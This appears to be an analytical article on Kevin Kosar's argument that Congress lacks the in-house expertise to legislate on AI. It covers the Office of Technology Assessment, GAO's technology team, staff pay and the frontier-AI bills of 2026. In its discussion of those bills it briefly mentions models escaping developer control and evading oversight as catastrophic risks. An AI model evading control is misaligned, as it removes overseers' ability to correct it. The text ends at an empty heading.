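# Kevin Kosar on whether Congress can competently legislate on artificial intelligence

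## Kosar's argument about Congress and AI

Kevin R. Kosar is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, and he studies the United States Congress. He argues that Congress writes laws on complicated subjects with too few experts of its own, and he treats artificial intelligence as the newest of those subjects.

Kosar worked for Congress from 2003 to 2014 at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the office in the Library of Congress that answers members' questions and writes policy reports for them. He was later a vice president at the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, according to a witness biography from House Administration Committee Democrats (2024). He also co-edited *Congress Overwhelmed* (University of Chicago Press, 2020), a book on congressional capacity, meaning the people, knowledge, money and procedures that Congress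 has for making laws and overseeing the executive branch.

Kosar has said little about AI. His fullest remarks are in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. He is one of several people interviewed for the article, and he discusses who should advise the people writing AI rules but takes no position on what the rules should contain. A longer podcast conversation from the same year, Andy Craig's *A Bloated Executive and a Starved Congress Is a Bad Combination*, covers how Congress works in much more depth but does not discuss AI. Kosar's *Journalism* page lists dozens of his articles from March 2023 to August 2026. Only one title names AI, that of a May 2026 column on a House subcommittee that is rolling out AI and other upgrades. The Postal Service comes up far more often.

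### Who writes a federal bill

Members of Congress rarely draft laws themselves. The average House member represents about 740,000 voters and has 18 employees, Kosar told Craig, and staff do most of the legislative work. These personal staff work for one member and cover whatever issues that member takes up, which may be crop insurance one week and chatbots the next.

Committee staff specialise more. In the textbook procedure, a member introduces a bill, a committee holds hearings on it and amends it, the full chamber votes, and the House and Senate then settle their differences. Committee staff choose hearing topics and witnesses, write the briefing memos, and frequently write the questions that members read out. Some are professional staff, who are supposed to keep their jobs when the other party takes over. The rest are political staff, and Kosar thinks the House has too many of them.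 He also points out that a bill that has died in committee can still become law if party leaders slip it into a 2,000-page spending package. An AI provision passed this way would bypass much of the scrutiny committee staff can give it.

Nonpartisan support agencies inside the legislative branch assist both groups. CRS supplies research and legal analysis on almost any topic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost. Lawyers in the House counsel's office turn rough text into bills that members can introduce. Congress defunded its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, and a team inside GAO now does part of that office's work.

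Congress also gets plenty of advice from outside. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says members' sources on science and technology include executive agencies, universities, think tanks, lobbyists, the National Academies and specialists placed temporarily in congressional offices.

### From amateurs to advisers

Kosar does not regret that legislators are amateurs, since a representative democracy is supposed to send people from different trades and places to its capital. This matters less in many parliamentary systems, where civil servants in the executive branch develop much of the policy, but the American system leaves the writing of laws to Congress. Its members therefore need professional help, and over the past century Congress created CRS, GAO and CBO to provide it. Kosar told Transformer that AI is "a version of a very long-term story" about professionalising the legislature.

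Kosar thinks Congress gets little help on technology. He says members and their staff are seldom at "the bleeding edge" of science, and he rates the GAO team as "better than nothing". The reporter, not Kosar, says that lobbyists, companies and outside groups fill the vacuum. Kosar says only that legislators need a broker who can help them "understand what they're not being told".

The article's most vivid evidence of this gap comes from Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Congressional staff tell him that their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. This is an anecdote, and Hammond's organisation has some stake in the diagnosis because it runs a fellowship that trains such staff. But *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) offers a similar picture from a senator's side. Adam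 Schiff, a California Democrat who has since introduced one of the main AI bills, calls himself "far from an expert" and credits four years of learning from "experts, companies and researchers". He is not sure all his colleagues have done the same.

Kosar accepts that Congress will not hire advisers at the cutting edge of AI. He wants people who are "very advanced in their knowledge", more so than the average legislator, and who can improve the deliberations.

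The comparison with the average legislator sets a very low standard by itself, one that a good graduate student would meet. The broker's job demands more. To notice what a company has left out of a briefing, an adviser has to know the subject well enough to expect it and has to owe the company nothing.

### The Great American AI Act as a test

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law that shows what such advisers would do. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) covers audits of AI developers, worker retraining, cybersecurity and research funding in about 270 pages. DLA Piper notes in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that parts of the text come from earlier bipartisan bills. It was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before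 they introduce a bill, so minor flaws are to be expected.

The draft's strictest rules, for example, cover frontier models, and its definition of these sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Whether the threshold is right depends on how closely computing power tracks danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the definition counts the computing used for the small model but doesn't mention the large one.

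CRS could readily tell a member how the draft's definitions compare with existing law. The Future of Privacy Forum, an outside group, made that comparison in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It found, for instance, that the draft exempts any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from the frontier category, while the comparable state laws apply a revenue test only to their "large" developers. Whether computing power is the right measure at all is a question for GAO's technology team or a specialist on loan to a member's office.

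Under the draft, the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would send Congress recommended updates to the definitions every year from January 2028. But Congress would need someone to judge them, and the transparency rules expire three years after enactment. If the draft had become law in the month it appeared, Congress would have received two sets of recommendations before the rules expired.

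A harder provision is the test of acceptable risk. A developer's precautions are adequate under the draft if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, through routes such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If B stands for the expected benefits, p for the chance of a catastrophe and H for the harm it would do, a plain reading of the test is

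p × H < B.

On that reading, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 10 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected harm is only $10 billion. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count.

Nobody has good figures for p, inside Congress or out. Estimating it is different from the work of CBO's economists, who estimate what a bill would cost. Kosar's broker would still be useful here. The broker could warn a member, without cutting-edge knowledge of AI, that this formula allows the most lucrative models the most risk. A company lobbyist has little reason to mention that.

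The audits raise a different problem, because they depend on methods that may not exist. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, in effect a safety auditor, within a year and every six months after that. Before granting a licence, CAISI's director must find that every element of the auditor's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk in each category. If no method can support that finding for, say, the risk that a model evades control, the director can either license nobody or grant licences without adequate evidence. A member should want to know which would happen before voting, and the GAO team could study the question.

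Some of the draft's problems have nothing to do with AI. One subsection requires audits every six months, and a later one lets the director demand them "more frequently than once every 12 months", though the regular schedule is already more frequent than that. More seriously, the draft bars any government from regulating companies using information they give CAISI under its list of duties, but that list includes receiving audit reports and referring violations for enforcement. A developer's lawyer could use this conflict to contest enforcement. Catching it takes a careful legal reader, and Congress has such readers at CRS and in the House counsel's office.

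The draft would also put new expertise in the executive branch, where CAISI sits. It authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and exempts it from normal pay rules when it hires technical staff. Kosar has not commented on these clauses, but they fit his complaint to Craig that legislators have every incentive to build up the executive and very little to build up themselves.

### From the draft to the bills of December 2026

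The most prominent objection to the draft concerned preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, and had little to do with computing thresholds. Roll Call put preemption in its headline, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

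On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the draft's part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress on any subject. The computing threshold stayed at 10²⁶, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would preempt less state law than the draft. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but would generally leave the states free to govern how people deploy and use AI.

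In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan credited outside critics with many of the improvements. This counts somewhat against Kosar, since the draft got better in under two months with advice that Congress did not pay for. But Congress has no control over who volunteers. In October the AI company Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said it would require testing, public transparency, independent evaluation and strong security. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A congressional office with both bills needs someone who can compare them and works for neither camp.

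Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that month that eleven had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals on frontier AI as of 4 December. None is law. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which no longer carries Obernolte's name; Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in force, a sharp change from June.

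The three bills differ in how much they prescribe. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. Both rely on independent verification organisations, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let CAISI require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but think its biggest flaw is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

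### Whether any legislature can know enough

Even if Congress hired everyone Kosar wants, it might still be unable to regulate AI well, because AI companies hold the relevant knowledge, much of it concerns models they have not released, and it goes out of date faster than a statute can change. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, agrees with much of this. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he wrote that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He still supports the FRONTIER Act because it relies on competing auditors rather than fixed technical rules.

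The objection is weaker against Kosar's standard than against a more ambitious one, because he never promised that Congress would match the companies. An adviser who tells a member that nobody can estimate p gives useful advice, particularly if the member is considering a bill that depends on p. Congress also has to choose despite its ignorance, since leaving AI to the companies and overriding the states are both decisions, and members would make either one knowing just as little.

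The objection is stronger when the rules are more specific. Advisers who merely know much more than the average legislator can probably help Congress write a disclosure law. They could not set a sensible ceiling on the growth of a model's capabilities, a job the SAFE AI Act gives to CAISI. Kosar's modest standard is most plausible when Congress leaves the hardest technical judgements to the executive branch, but this is in tension with his remark to Craig that he would rather see more policy made on Capitol Hill, where voters can walk in and complain.

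## The Office of Technology Assessment and its partial replacement

For 23 years Congress had technology advisers of roughly the kind Kosar wants. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when its committees were relying on executive agencies to explain the projects those agencies wanted money for. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican who helped found the office, complained that this left Congress "outmanned and outgunned", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). The founding law required OTA to give lawmakers early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects, through studies that specialists call technology assessments.

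### How OTA produced a report

Studies usually began with a request from a committee's chair, its senior minority member, or a majority of its members. OTA's board and director could also start studies, but the staff could not simply pursue topics that interested them.

The board then had to approve the request. It consisted of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, and it appointed the director.

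Once a study was approved, OTA's staff reviewed existing research and brought in outside advisers. The same panel would include experts and interested parties who disagreed with each other, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). For a 1990 report on cheaper spacecraft, for example, the staff drew on researchers at a university, an aerospace company and NASA.

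The finished report explained what the evidence showed and set out the advantages and drawbacks of policy options, but it didn't recommend one, leaving the choice to members of Congress. Such a report on AI audits would have covered which safety tests work and the possible effects of licensing auditors, requiring disclosure or doing nothing.

The committee that requested a study received the full report, and every member could get a summary. According to the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns for the office's return, reports typically ran 100 to 300 pages and OTA's staff peaked at nearly 150 (CSRL, 2026). The most thorough studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OTA's staff also answered questions from committees and individual members.

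In *Bring in the Nerds*, a paper for the R Street Institute, Graves and Kosar (2018) write that OTA produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other products. Its final budget was $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. They credit OTA's advice on computer purchasing at the Social Security Administration with saving $368 million, enough to fund OTA at its final budget for almost 17 years. Savings like these are hard to attribute, since the agency might have found some of the savings without OTA.

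### Why Congress closed it

OTA had a bad start. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, of taking over the agency. Some board members had their own aides working at OTA. John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, dismissed 15 per cent of the staff and kept the office out of party fights, and the board stopped taking part in hiring.

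This won OTA respect from both parties, though not from everyone. In 1984 the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a paper critical of President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. OTA refused, and many conservatives remembered the paper as a partisan attack.

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut spending, including Congress's spending on itself. OTA was the smallest support agency and an easy target for the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich. Forty-eight House Republicans joined Democrats in one attempt to save its work by moving it to CRS, but Republican leaders pressed harder and the attempt failed. According to a later House Science Committee hearing, Sherry Boehlert, one of OTA's Republican defenders, argued that the public wanted Congress to do more with less, not to "do more knowing less". OTA closed on 29 September 1995 and let go its remaining staff, whose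 number Kosar has given as both 140 and 120.

Kosar blames the closure mainly on OTA's reputation among Republicans as a Democratic project. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that keeps OTA's archive and supports its revival, argues that too few members ever used it. Her explanation fits the evidence better. Prominent Republican senators had come to support OTA by the 1980s, and Graves and Kosar themselves note that Congress could abolish it without disrupting daily work, whereas CRS was too useful to lose. Party resentment may explain why Republican leaders wanted a cut, but they could close OTA easily because few members relied on it.

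### The case in *Bring in the Nerds*

Graves and Kosar, then colleagues at R Street, based their case for reviving OTA on three technologies that legislators had handled badly. Their title comes from a 2011 fight over online piracy, when Representative Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican, objected that a committee was about to "reconfigure the internet" without "bringing in the nerds". Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, had warned that the House piracy bill would undermine work on DNSSEC, a system that helps computers check that a web address leads to the right place. The bill and its Senate counterpart failed after a public backlash.

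Encryption caused similar trouble. In 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein proposed a law to help police who could not read encrypted data. Security experts called it technically illiterate, and Graves and Kosar thought it would have devastated American technology companies. They also cite a 2011 Nevada law on self-driving cars, whose definition was so broad that it covered cruise control.

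Legislators wrote bad technical rules in these cases, but it is not clear that OTA would have stopped them. Outside critics caught the faults in the piracy and encryption bills, and neither became law. The encryption dispute was also partly about how much privacy to give up for policing, which no technical report can settle, and OTA did not advise Nevada. In these cases, though, the criticism came late, after the sponsors had committed themselves in public. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Fast Company that OTA's experts helped Congress before special interests had grown around a technology "like barnacles" (reproduced in the Tech Policy Lab's *Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment*, 2025).

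The paper says little about AI. It lists AI among the coming breakthroughs, mentions its use in medical diagnosis, and discusses a federal commission that Calo had proposed to advise on AI and robotics. Graves and Kosar worried mainly that panic over new technology would lead to heavy-handed laws. Both supporters and opponents of strict AI rules could benefit from a better-informed Congress, but Graves and Kosar were writing mostly for the opponents.

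Congress had never repealed OTA's founding law, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. Graves and Kosar proposed few changes to the old design. They would have let the minority leader in each chamber choose their own party's board members, since the original law gave the majority's officers formal power over all twelve seats.

Their replies to the standard objections vary in strength. On cost, they note that OTA's $22 million budget was small compared with CRS's $106 million and GAO's $555 million. They also mention a proposal to restart OTA with $2.5 million, but an office that small could not do what the old one did. On bias, they cite the reforms under Gibbons and note that the missile defence programme OTA criticised proved unworkable with 1980s technology. They concede that an expert office might encourage Congress to regulate more, but reply that it could also warn against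 harmful programmes, as OTA sometimes did.

The objection about duplication has become stronger since 2018. Graves and Kosar answered that GAO was mainly an auditor, that CRS had few technology specialists and rarely brought outsiders into its reports, and that the National Academies, a private body, took little of its work from Congress. GAO's technology assessment unit was very small then but is now large.

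### Would members use it?

Kosar addressed the slowness of OTA's reports a year later in *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*, an online debate in Cato Unbound, which is published by the libertarian Cato Institute. The old office had put most of its effort into long studies, and Kosar suggested that a new one spend more of its time answering members' questions, with a modest staff who could call on experts around the world. For example, if an intelligence agency claimed that a hostile state was turning a new toxin into a weapon, the office would quickly find experts on the toxin to brief Congress.

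Betsy Wright Hawkings, who had spent most of 25 years on Capitol Hill as a chief of staff, doubted that OTA deserved its reputation. She wrote that most ordinary members did not know it existed. She wanted a new office that would modernise Congress's own technology and help members serve constituents. Kosar accepted that a revived OTA could advise on such upgrades but thought that members would resent a support agency that pushed them to change how they worked. He also feared that an office devoted to computer systems would not give Congress the policy advice it needed.

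Will Rinehart, then at the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued that OTA's neutrality had left it with few enemies but no loyal supporters. Congress had created it partly to gain power over the White House, and he saw little interest in that in 2019. Kosar answered that every support agency annoys members sooner or later, and that a new OTA could win allies by working closely with committees and answering questions quickly.

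Rinehart's other argument is harder to answer. When Google's chief executive testified, several Republicans spent their time on alleged political bias in search results, and reporters took this as ignorance. Rinehart thought they had a good reason to ask, since politicians care how they appear in searches, and television and social media reward them for raising the issue. Expert advice does not change that incentive. Even if an office gave members better answers, they might still want something else from a hearing, including one on AI.

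Berin Szóka, the president of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, thought the whole argument was over very little money. House Democrats were proposing $6 million for OTA, while two federal regulators he dealt with together had 127 times as much. He cared more about experienced committee staff. Kosar agreed that Congress was badly outmatched, but warned that committee staff tend to leave quickly and have to support their party's agenda.

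### GAO's technology team

Congress never funded the new OTA. In 2018 it told GAO to expand its science and technology work, and in 2019 GAO set up the Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team (STAA). The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, including engineers, biologists and chemists, and has issued almost 150 reports, according to GAO.

Two of its recent products concern AI. In May 2026 the team published GAO's framework for comparing American AI capabilities with those of other countries, which analysts can use to decide which factors matter most and to develop policy options. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, found that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale, for example by writing convincing fraudulent messages. It describes a June incident in which attackers had several AI agents test malicious code against security products.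 It also found that defenders can use AI to search source code for weaknesses.

It is unclear whether either document has changed a bill. The cybersecurity study is only weeks old, and the framework is a tool for analysts rather than a proposal members could vote on. GAO's count of reports measures output, and OTA also produced many reports.

Kosar's 2019 doubts about GAO help explain why he calls STAA "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement for OTA. He wrote then that GAO was not known for quick answers and that its culture was closer to that of an accounting firm than a think tank. He was "not fully persuaded" that it could consistently produce good, timely work on technology.

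STAA's assessments set out options for policymakers, as OTA's did. STAA also does part of what Kosar wanted from a new OTA, since GAO (2025) lists connecting Congress with outside experts among STAA's services.

OTA and STAA differ more in who controls the work. Committees can request studies from GAO, and laws can require them, but no board of members approves each technology assessment. STAA answers to the comptroller general, who heads GAO and serves a 15-year term. This protects a study from party leaders better than OTA's board could, but it also means no bipartisan group of legislators has chosen the topic and has a reason to read the result. STAA's budget also depends on GAO's, and House appropriators approved a 49 per cent cut to GAO in 2025, according to CSRL's *OTA*.

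Kosar's doubts about speed are now partly out of date. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in a database of parliamentary technology studies, dates the start of the cybersecurity project to May 2026, so GAO apparently finished it in about six months. That is reasonable for a thorough study but too slow for a member with a vote next week.

Germany's parliament kept its technology assessment office, so it did not have to create one when ChatGPT was released. About six months later, the office published a study of generative AI, one of the first from any parliament, according to Transformer. The comparison with Congress has limits, because Germany has a parliamentary system and a prompt study does not necessarily lead to a better law.

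### The current attempts at revival

On 29 October 2026, five House members introduced a bill to reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) names the sponsors. Beyer is also behind the SAFE AI Act, and Obernolte, the only Republican of the five, co-wrote the Great American AI Act. Even technically able members need help outside their own fields. Sean Casten, another sponsor, says he can judge energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise on cybersecurity.

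*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. An employee on leave from an AI company would bring current knowledge, but might hesitate to point out what that company had left out of a briefing.

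Much of this design appeared in earlier bills. According to AIP's summary, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the 2019 version was already meant to speed up the work and let any member request a study, which would have met part of Hawkings's complaint. A 2023 summary with the same title from Sen. Luján's office describes similar terms. Neither bill passed, and the new one will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

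The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would instead create a congressional science and technology adviser with its own office. In testimony to House appropriators, Wilson (2026) proposed an office to help Congress adopt AI in its own work, which is closer to what Hawkings had in mind. GAO plans to hire AI experts under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026).

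Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, that Congress should rebuild OTA so that members have a source on AI other than the industry. He calls the old office "a resounding success" and its closure a blow struck for ignorance, but he skips over how few members used it. His tone may not help either. Years ago, Graves worried that a mostly Democratic campaign would make a revived office look partisan, so he and Kosar aimed their own case at Republicans.

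Supporters also differ widely on funding. The new bill specifies none, and the most recent request was for $6 million, the same sum House Democrats proposed in 2019. Graves now thinks an equivalent of the old OTA would need about $100 million a year and would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less. At OTA's final level of spending per employee, about $320,000 in today's money, $6 million would pay for about 19 people. If each of the 535 members of Congress sent them one question a year, and each answer took one person the full two weeks, answering them all would take the entire staff more than a year.

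## Staff pay, turnover and outside experts

Any technology office would send its reports to congressional staff, who have to understand them and decide what to tell the member. Kosar argues that Congress pays too little to keep staff who can do this well. He told Craig that the average staffer who helps write laws is 26, probably got the job by working on a campaign, and quits after about four years. The replacement then has to learn the job from scratch.

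Low pay limits whom an office can recruit, and it drives people out once they know enough to earn more elsewhere. Craig said lobbying firms will offer two or three times the $45,000 a junior aide might start on. In Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* (2026), Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns for government transparency, argues that lobbyists gain influence when a member's office loses institutional knowledge. Many of those lobbyists used to work in such offices. LegiStorm (2026), a company that sells data on Congress, counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45 per cent more than in 2024.

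### Pay, tenure and numbers

Junior staff earn more than Kosar's remarks suggest. He told Craig that nobody could start a family in Washington on $38,000 a year, but the House now has a minimum salary of $45,000. Issue One found that the share of aides earning less than a living wage fell from 13 per cent in 2020 to 4.6 per cent in 2023. Senior committee staff have done worse. The table takes its figures on members' offices from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) and its figures on committees from the Service's companion study.

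| House position | Median pay in 2025 (2026 dollars) | Change since 2001, after inflation | Change since 2016, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent, member's office | $62,921 | +7.6% | +13.4% |
| Legislative assistant, member's office | $80,110 | +4.4% | +17.7% |
| Legislative director, member's office | $122,657 | −0.9% | +4.1% |
| Professional staff member, committee | $129,509 | −13.8% | +14.3% |
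| Senior professional staff member, committee | $174,664 | −20.3% | +13.3% |

Senior professional staff on committees, who are among the people most likely to know a subject well, earn a fifth less than in 2001. The medians probably overstate pay a little, because CRS counted only people who held the same job for the whole year. Some of the committee samples are also small.

According to Transformer, AI companies such as Google, OpenAI and Nvidia offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match. The House caps staff pay at $228,000.

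The detailed figures on tenure are old. The Congressional Research Service found that from 2006 to 2016 the median House legislative assistant had been in the post for 1.2 years and the median legislative director for 1.7. In 2019 the average for all staff in members' offices was 2.5 years, according to the House of Representatives' *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019). Kosar's figure of four years could still be right, because these studies measured time in one job, and the count restarted when an aide was promoted.

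Pay also can't fully explain staff turnover. The *Congressional Capacity Brief* reports that the Senate recruits older and more experienced staff than the House, but does not necessarily pay more to people of the same age and experience. LegiStorm's turnover index for 2025 was 0.29 in the Senate and 0.72 in the House, though departures to the new Trump administration pushed up turnover that year. Senators have six-year terms and larger staffs, so their aides probably have steadier jobs and fewer subjects to cover.

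House committee staff have declined in number as well as in pay. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 1,170 committee staff in 2023, down from 1,891 in 1977 and a peak of 2,233 in 1992. He used telephone directories, so the numbers are approximate. The largest drop came in 1995, when the Republican majority that closed OTA also cut House committee staff by about a third. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the House's technology legislation, had 88 staff in 2023.

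Members' offices have stayed about the same size, but they are smaller than Kosar implied. He gave Craig a figure of 18 employees, which is the legal limit on full-time permanent staff. Petersen found an average of 15, of whom about eight worked in Washington. Staff also have a lot to do besides legislation. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and other messages a year, or about 150,000 for each member.

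The next generation of staff may be even smaller. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Omar Awan, a former House official who now runs a data company, found that offices are replacing permanent junior staff with interns. He counted 1,883 staff assistants and legislative correspondents or aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025, when members' offices also used more than 5,750 interns. Only 13 per cent of House interns since 2009 have stayed or come back.

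### What the staff surveys found

In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, asked senior aides to House members and senators how important various things were to Congress and how satisfied they were with each. In the best-known result, published in *State of the Congress* in 2017, 81 per cent of the aides called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch very important, and 24 per cent were very satisfied with their access.

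Brookings published the full answers, which are less alarming. Another 44 per cent of the aides were somewhat satisfied, and only 19 per cent were dissatisfied. They were much less satisfied with other things. Good Authority reports that 15 per cent were very satisfied with the knowledge and skills of congressional staff, and only 6 per cent with the time and resources members had to understand legislation.

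So these aides thought more highly of the experts at places like CRS than of their own offices' ability to do the work. This supports Kosar's case for better staff more than his case for a new technology agency. But the survey is ten years old and predates the current wave of AI bills. Its respondents worked for individual members, so it is weak evidence of what committee staff thought.

A second survey, the Congressional Capacity Survey, went to 8,485 people in 2017 and drew 441 replies, a response rate of about 5 per cent. LegBranch gives a margin of error of 4.5 per cent, which accounts for chance in who replied but not for the possibility that unhappy staff were more likely to answer. In this survey and a 2019 repeat, 40 to 45 per cent of staff saw the private sector as their next career step.

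Kosar co-edited *Congress Overwhelmed: The Decline in Congressional Capacity and the Prospects for Reform*, and the subtitle gives the editors' conclusion about Congress. Kosar told Craig that a Congress with "a chance at being competent" needs well-paid staff. The surveys are good evidence that staff lack time and knowledge, but weaker evidence that higher pay would fix this, since a better-paid aide would still have the same 150,000 messages to deal with.

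### How an office gets advice on an AI bill

Suppose a House member has a week to decide whether to cosponsor the FRONTIER Act. A legislative assistant who also covers several other subjects advises the member.

The assistant can start with the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which will explain how the bill fits with existing law. But a week may not be enough for a full written answer. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that when a deadline is too short for a fully cited memo, CRS analysts ask what the member most urgently needs to know and supply that.

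AI companies will also brief the office. Their staff can explain how a safety test works or what an audit involves, but the companies have a stake in the member's decision. Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), gave Transformer the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales.

The companies have plenty of lobbyists. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million, according to Transformer. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment's last annual budget in today's money. Meta and Google also lobby on many other subjects, so they spent less than these amounts on AI.

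Think tanks are another source. They usually have no product to sell, but many have a settled view on regulation, and some take money from companies. If there is time, the assistant could call two that disagree. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI runs a yearly boot camp for congressional staff, which would help the assistant understand what a frontier model is but would be less help with a newly rewritten clause in a bill.

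For that, the office needs a specialist who can read the new text the same day.

### Borrowed specialists

Several programmes try to provide Congress with outside technical experts. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in federal agencies as well as Congress. An outside organisation usually pays the fellows, so the office gets technical help at little or no cost, but only for a limited time.

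FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration, so an office gains no extra staff but keeps the person who took the course. Hammond told Transformer that technical talent is scarce overall and "especially on the right". FAI also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, which offers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

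Critics say that technology fellowships too often have links to the industry. A fellow whose salary comes from technology money, or who hopes to work for an AI company afterwards, has a reason to go easy on the companies, even if nobody asks for a favour. The fellow may also come to see the industry's framing of a problem as neutral, which is harder for a busy chief of staff to notice.

But many of the people who understand AI best already work for AI companies, so Congress would lose a lot of good candidates if it refused anyone with ties to the industry. How much those ties matter probably depends on the job. A fellow with industry ties can safely explain how developers measure computing power, because other experts can easily check the answer, but should not be a member's only adviser on whether developers should be liable for the harm their models do.

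Kosar told Transformer that he sees industry-funded and privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the technology industry for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

### Whether Congress could hire them

House rules cap staff pay at $228,000, nearly three times what the median legislative assistant earns, so the House could pay specialists much more than it pays most staff. But a member's office would struggle to do this because its budget is fixed. A specialist paid $200,000 would earn more than the typical House chief of staff (about $190,000) or the member ($174,000).

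Committees are a better place for such people because their senior professional staff already earn about $175,000 and their work is more specialised. Paying ten specialists the maximum salary would cost $2.3 million a year.

That is too little to attract many leading AI researchers, but it could attract the kind of adviser Kosar describes. The fellowships show that some technical people are willing to work in Congress for a while. Keeping them is harder, because lobbying firms would be eager to hire people with experience of both AI and Congress.

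Britain has gone further with its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could recruit top specialists. But the institute is part of the executive, so its exemption is not evidence that a legislature would pay for AI expertise. It is closer to CAISI than to a congressional committee, and the Great American AI draft would have given CAISI a similar exemption.

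Congress could pay its staff more without an exemption. In the House, the Speaker sets the pay cap by order and could raise it. The obstacle is political. Kosar told Craig that members are "exceedingly afraid" of attacks for spending more on themselves.

### Whether AI tools can fill the gap

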